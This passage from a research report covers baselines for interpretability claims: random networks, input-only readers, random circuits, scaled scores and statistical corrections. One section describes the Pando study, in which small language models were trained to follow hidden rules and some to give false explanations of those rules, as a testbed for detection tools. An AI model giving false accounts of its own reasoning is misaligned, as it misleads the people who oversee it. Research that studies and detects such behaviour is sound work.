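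The researchers repeated the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. They averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then split the activations at every layer into principal components, the directions in which they vary most. At the usual 5% threshold, some components correlated with whether a review was positive, but a standard correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations. A probe on the same network also predicted sentiment better than guessing. That result is probably real, and if so, no statistical correction would remove it. Random layers still give "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, and those words predict sentiment.

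The proposed remedy is to apply the whole method to B randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies each time:

- **Sentiment, in BERT.** Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. The trained model's advantage did grow in later layers, so this is weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.
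- **Parts of speech, in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat the most common tag.
- **Locations of places, in a small Pythia model.** The random copies kept the trained word embeddings. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude from these embeddings alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers ended up slightly better than the random ones.

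Random weights are one baseline, and others test narrower claims. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block matters. Comparison with a partly trained copy shows whether the finding depends on the later stages of training. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, which takes very little compute. This suits claims about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes them together, but it can't test an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the rotated direction.

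According to the paper, full randomisation removes all dead-salmon results by design. This is slightly overstated, because a test at the 5% level will still let through up to one random network in twenty. The paper's larger point is that even a perfect version of this test is weak. Passing it shows that a result doesn't come from random computation, but several incompatible explanations of the trained network may all pass.

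The paper's small example has duplicate pathways. A model copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Each node alone makes a perfectly faithful circuit, and the two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't decide between them. To distinguish the explanations, a researcher has to set A to 1 while X is 0. The model then outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, so only the circuit with both nodes remains. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

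### Seven baselines for four kinds of claim

This report proposes the set of baselines below. The individual baselines come from the research described so far, and the proposal is mainly about which claims should have to beat which ones.

| Baseline | Construction | Claim it tests | Counterpart in dataset research | What beating it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant or mean answer | Always give the most common label, the mean activation or an empty description | All four | The most-common-label rule; the agent that does nothing | That the score comes from more than surface cues |
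| Input-only reader | Train a model on the same examples, with the text in place of the activations | Advantage | The hypothesis-only model | That a stronger reader would also lose |
| Copying | Submit the nearby text as the description, or patch the whole activation | Advantage; mechanism | None | That the explanation is true |
| Shuffled or arbitrary labels | Give each word, position or source one random label, then train again | Presence | Random pairing of questions and passages | That the model uses the property |
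| Randomised network | Repeat the whole method, including any training, on copies with random weights | Mechanism; presence, if the claim is that training created the information | None | That the explanation is the only one that fits |
| Random explanation of equal size | Draw random words, directions or connections, as many as in the real explanation | Use; mechanism | None | That the explanation is complete, or that every part is necessary |
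| Cue and concept disagree | Collect examples of all four combinations, each from several sources | Presence; use; mechanism | HANS and contrast sets | That no other cue explains the score |

A claim has to beat only the baselines relevant to it. Suppose a probe finds the recipient's name in the activation at "to" in the sentence about Mary and John. A model given only the sentence would do at least as well, so requiring the probe to beat it would reject a true claim that the activation contains the name. The relevant baselines are a constant answer, arbitrary labels, and sentences in which a rule such as "answer with the first name" fails. A randomised network is relevant only if the researcher also claims that training put the name there or made it easier to extract.

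Researchers need an intervention to support a claim that the model uses the named concept. The equivalent of the constant-answer baseline is the model's output without any intervention. A second baseline is a change of the same size in a random direction, which shows how much any disturbance moves the output. Prompts in which the cue and the concept disagree can then show whether the output changed as it would if the model used the concept. Researchers have to measure that change in the model's answers, not with the probe.

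Claims about mechanism require the most tests. Researchers should also run the search that found the circuit or algorithm on random networks, because a flexible search can succeed there. The result should beat random explanations of equal size. Copying can also score highly, which limits what a high score shows. None of the seven baselines can distinguish between two good explanations, so a researcher who claims to have found "the" mechanism should also test a rival explanation.

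Random circuits are a fairly weak baseline. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds a second baseline of equal size, made of the components with the largest weights. Choosing components this way ignores the task but avoids parts of the network that do very little, so a circuit that beats only the random baseline may just be a collection of the network's more active components.

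A claim that a tool has an advantage should be tested mainly against a model that reads only the input. This baseline should get the same training examples as the tool and be about as large, because an untrained or much smaller model would make almost any tool look good. For a verbalizer, the nearby text itself is a baseline that requires even less compute, as Bazzani and Mossing found with the last 12 tokens.

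Passing one of these tests rules out only one explanation of the score. Feng and colleagues compare it to not having one particular ailment, which doesn't mean a patient is healthy. Failing a test is also inconclusive, and Srikanth and Rudinger treat a strong partial-input score as only a warning sign.

### A common scale

Researchers judge autoencoders by reconstruction, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much they change behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that all three can steer a model's output, and yet their scores can't be compared. Part of the problem disappears if researchers treat every score as the 92% probe accuracy was treated, as a share of the room that its baseline left:

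scaled score = (score − strongest baseline) / (ceiling − strongest baseline)

The scaled score uses only the baselines that suit the claim. A score of 0 means the tool did no better than the strongest of them, and 1 means it reached the ceiling.

Suppose a tool scores 0.80, its strongest baseline scores 0.64, and the ceiling is 1. Its scaled score is the share of the gap between baseline and ceiling that it closes, which is 0.16/0.36, or 0.44. In the sparse probing result from Korznikov and colleagues, fully trained autoencoders score 0.72 and the best frozen ones score 0.69, so the scaled score is 0.03/0.31, or 0.10. The first tool closes over four times as much of its gap, though the raw scores of 0.80 and 0.72 look similar.

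The ceiling is often a guess. If some test labels are wrong, even a perfect tool can't score 1. With a ceiling of 0.80 instead of 1, the autoencoders' scaled score rises from 0.10 to 0.03/0.11, or 0.27. Researchers can sometimes estimate the ceiling by training something directly for the score. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of its own input each layer of an image classifier preserves. They compared trained and random layers with a layer of the same width that they had trained only to preserve its input. That layer gives a realistic estimate of the ceiling for its size, although a better training run might preserve more. When nobody can estimate the ceiling, it is most honest to report the scaled score for two or three plausible values.

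A small gap also makes the scaled score noisy. If 0.72 and 0.69 each had a standard error of 0.01, the scaled score of 0.10 would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.18. Several runs are therefore essential when the tool and the baseline have similar scores. Korznikov and colleagues' results at sparsity levels outside their main comparison come from single runs.

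If the gap between baseline and ceiling is close to zero, the formula gives meaningless results, as Wu and Barez found with the usual recovery formula on a single exam question. The software from Seth and colleagues marks a faithfulness score as invalid in that case. It also reports how many standard deviations a circuit scores above random circuits, which can be a large number even when the improvement is small. If random circuits average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a circuit that scores 0.25 is five standard deviations above them, but its scaled score is only 0.06. In the experiment on place names, the trained layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones but only slightly better at locating places.

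Testing many layers, heads or concepts raises the risk of a false positive. With BERT's twelve layers and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one would be 46% if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042 here. The smallest p-value that 100 random copies can produce is 1/101, or 0.0099, so no layer could pass. Reaching the corrected threshold takes at least 239 copies. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random copy requires fewer copies, because it is a single test and needs no correction.

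Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it harder to reject a test's null hypothesis. When Shi and colleagues tested circuits for unnecessary connections, their null hypothesis was that every connection matters. Their Bonferroni correction therefore makes it harder to show that a connection is unnecessary, so a large circuit with a few useless connections can pass more easily.

#### A similar ratio from the sciences

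Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, use a related ratio to check deep learning papers in the physical and life sciences:

simple baseline strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep learning method − trivial)

A "trivial" score here is that of a constant answer or a fixed rule. Researchers took 36 prediction tasks from papers in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and had Claude Opus 5 write a baseline program for each. Each program had to run within 30 minutes, without a graphics processor or pretrained model. The median baseline strength was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method.

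In the examples above, if guessing scores 0.50, the baseline that scores 0.64 against the tool's 0.80 has a strength of 0.14/0.30, or 47%. The frozen autoencoders have a strength of 0.19/0.22, or 86%.

Baseline strength has the advantage of needing no ceiling, but it can't show whether there was much left to gain. A baseline of 0.69 against a tool at 0.72 gets 86% whether the best possible score is 0.73 or 1. It is also uninformative when the tool barely beats the constant answer, because the denominator is close to zero. Ellington and colleagues warn that the value depends on the choice of trivial predictor, and that equal steps on the scale need not be equally useful. The same warnings apply to the scaled score. Scaled scores of 0.4 for reconstruction and 0.4 for accuracy represent the same share of their respective gaps, but one gap may matter far more than the other.

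The 95.5% is an inexact measure of how little deep learning added, because the program's instructions often stated the published score, 23 of 180 attempts produced nothing that could be scored, and the baselines were not always simple (47 of the 157 scored programs used a deep learning library). Even so, the result removes one excuse for leaving baselines out. If a language model can write a competitive baseline in one attempt, it can probably write an input-only reader for most probing papers too.

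### Objections to baselines

#### Random networks keep much of their input

A random network passes on a scrambled version of its input, so a good interpretability method should find something in it. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiment.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticize the test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. A random network that represents its input well may produce the same map, and the similarity is not evidence against the method.

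Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map is different. Some networks had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, or to name a shape drawn beside the digit. Another classified pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. Guided BackProp, which had failed on ordinary pictures, now produced maps that clearly differed from a random network's and highlighted the right object. They judged the maps mostly by looking at examples, but the result weakens the case against Guided BackProp, because the choice of pictures may partly explain why its earlier maps resembled a random network's.

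This is a good reason to use the random-network baseline only for claims about what training added. The baseline is still useful for those claims, since trained networks often outscore random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for features in the raw dimensions of three language models. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and random versions scored 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With a ceiling of 1, the scaled scores are between 0.40 and 0.51, though each model had only one random version. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a fork, need not be rare in the way that many words are, so a random network can't simply carry them over from its input.

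Researchers can also make a random network more like the trained one by copying one trained property at a time, as Spiridonov and colleagues did with random layers. Copying the directions a layer responds to raised the amount of recoverable input in 11 of 13 models, while copying how strongly it responds to each direction tended to lower it. Unlike a comparison with a fully random network, this can show which trained property produced a difference.

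#### Researchers can choose a baseline that wins or loses

A researcher can make an interpretability tool look good by comparing it with a badly trained text classifier, and a critic can keep enlarging the classifier until it beats the tool. *Pando* shows how much the comparison also depends on the information the baseline receives. In it, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request if logging is off and the risk is above 70. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned none. A larger model then received ten of a small model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict further decisions.

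When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for a reason worked at least as well as any tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points over a baseline with the same ten decisions. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Whether a tool beats the baseline can therefore depend on whether the baseline includes asking a truthful model for its reasons.

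Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add for an ideal predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new case X, D is the list of known decisions, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. I is the information that W adds about Y once the predictor has X, D and V, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a tool adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If V already reveals the rule, W adds nothing and the limit is zero.

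Researchers can answer this objection by fixing the baseline's inputs, training data and tuning budget before they see the results. Spiridonov and colleagues likewise set their rule for deciding when a copied property explains a difference in advance. Researchers can also report results against baselines of several strengths. Shi and colleagues vary the size of their random circuits because the size at which a circuit stops beating them is more informative than a single win. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, and naming a baseline in advance is a simple way to meet that requirement.

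A test set chosen to defeat the baseline is much harder to guard against. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a multiple-choice test whose creators picked wrong answers that fooled a group of weak classifiers. BERT, which was stronger and read the whole question, solved it easily. Building a verbalizer test by discarding every question that a text-only model gets right would run the same risk, because the remaining questions would be hard for that model but a better text-only model might answer them all.

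Written checklists help catch omissions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a circuit description gives evidence for each of a set of basic requirements. This can reveal a missing baseline, but it can't establish whether a baseline is fair.

#### Useful tools that beat nothing

Many tools are for exploring, and a tool that helps researchers find a good question is useful even if a text classifier scores higher on labelled examples. The dead-salmon paper exempts exploratory work from its framework, along with studies of what people find understandable.

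A tool can help without adding information. The limit in *Pando* applies to an ideal predictor that misses nothing in the evidence it already has. People and language models miss a great deal, so a tool that only draws attention to a parameter name in a long transcript could save hours. It could be useful in this way even if an input-only reader matches its accuracy.

A claim that a tool is useful is also a claim of advantage, so it needs its own comparison. If the benefit is speed, the baseline is the time a person or model takes with the transcript alone. If the benefit is new hypotheses, the baseline is the number of correct hypotheses a language model produces from a description of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used this baseline to test four findings from natural language autoencoders. Without such a comparison, a researcher can still say that a tool was useful on a particular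 occasion, as long as the evidence isn't the tool's accuracy on some other task.
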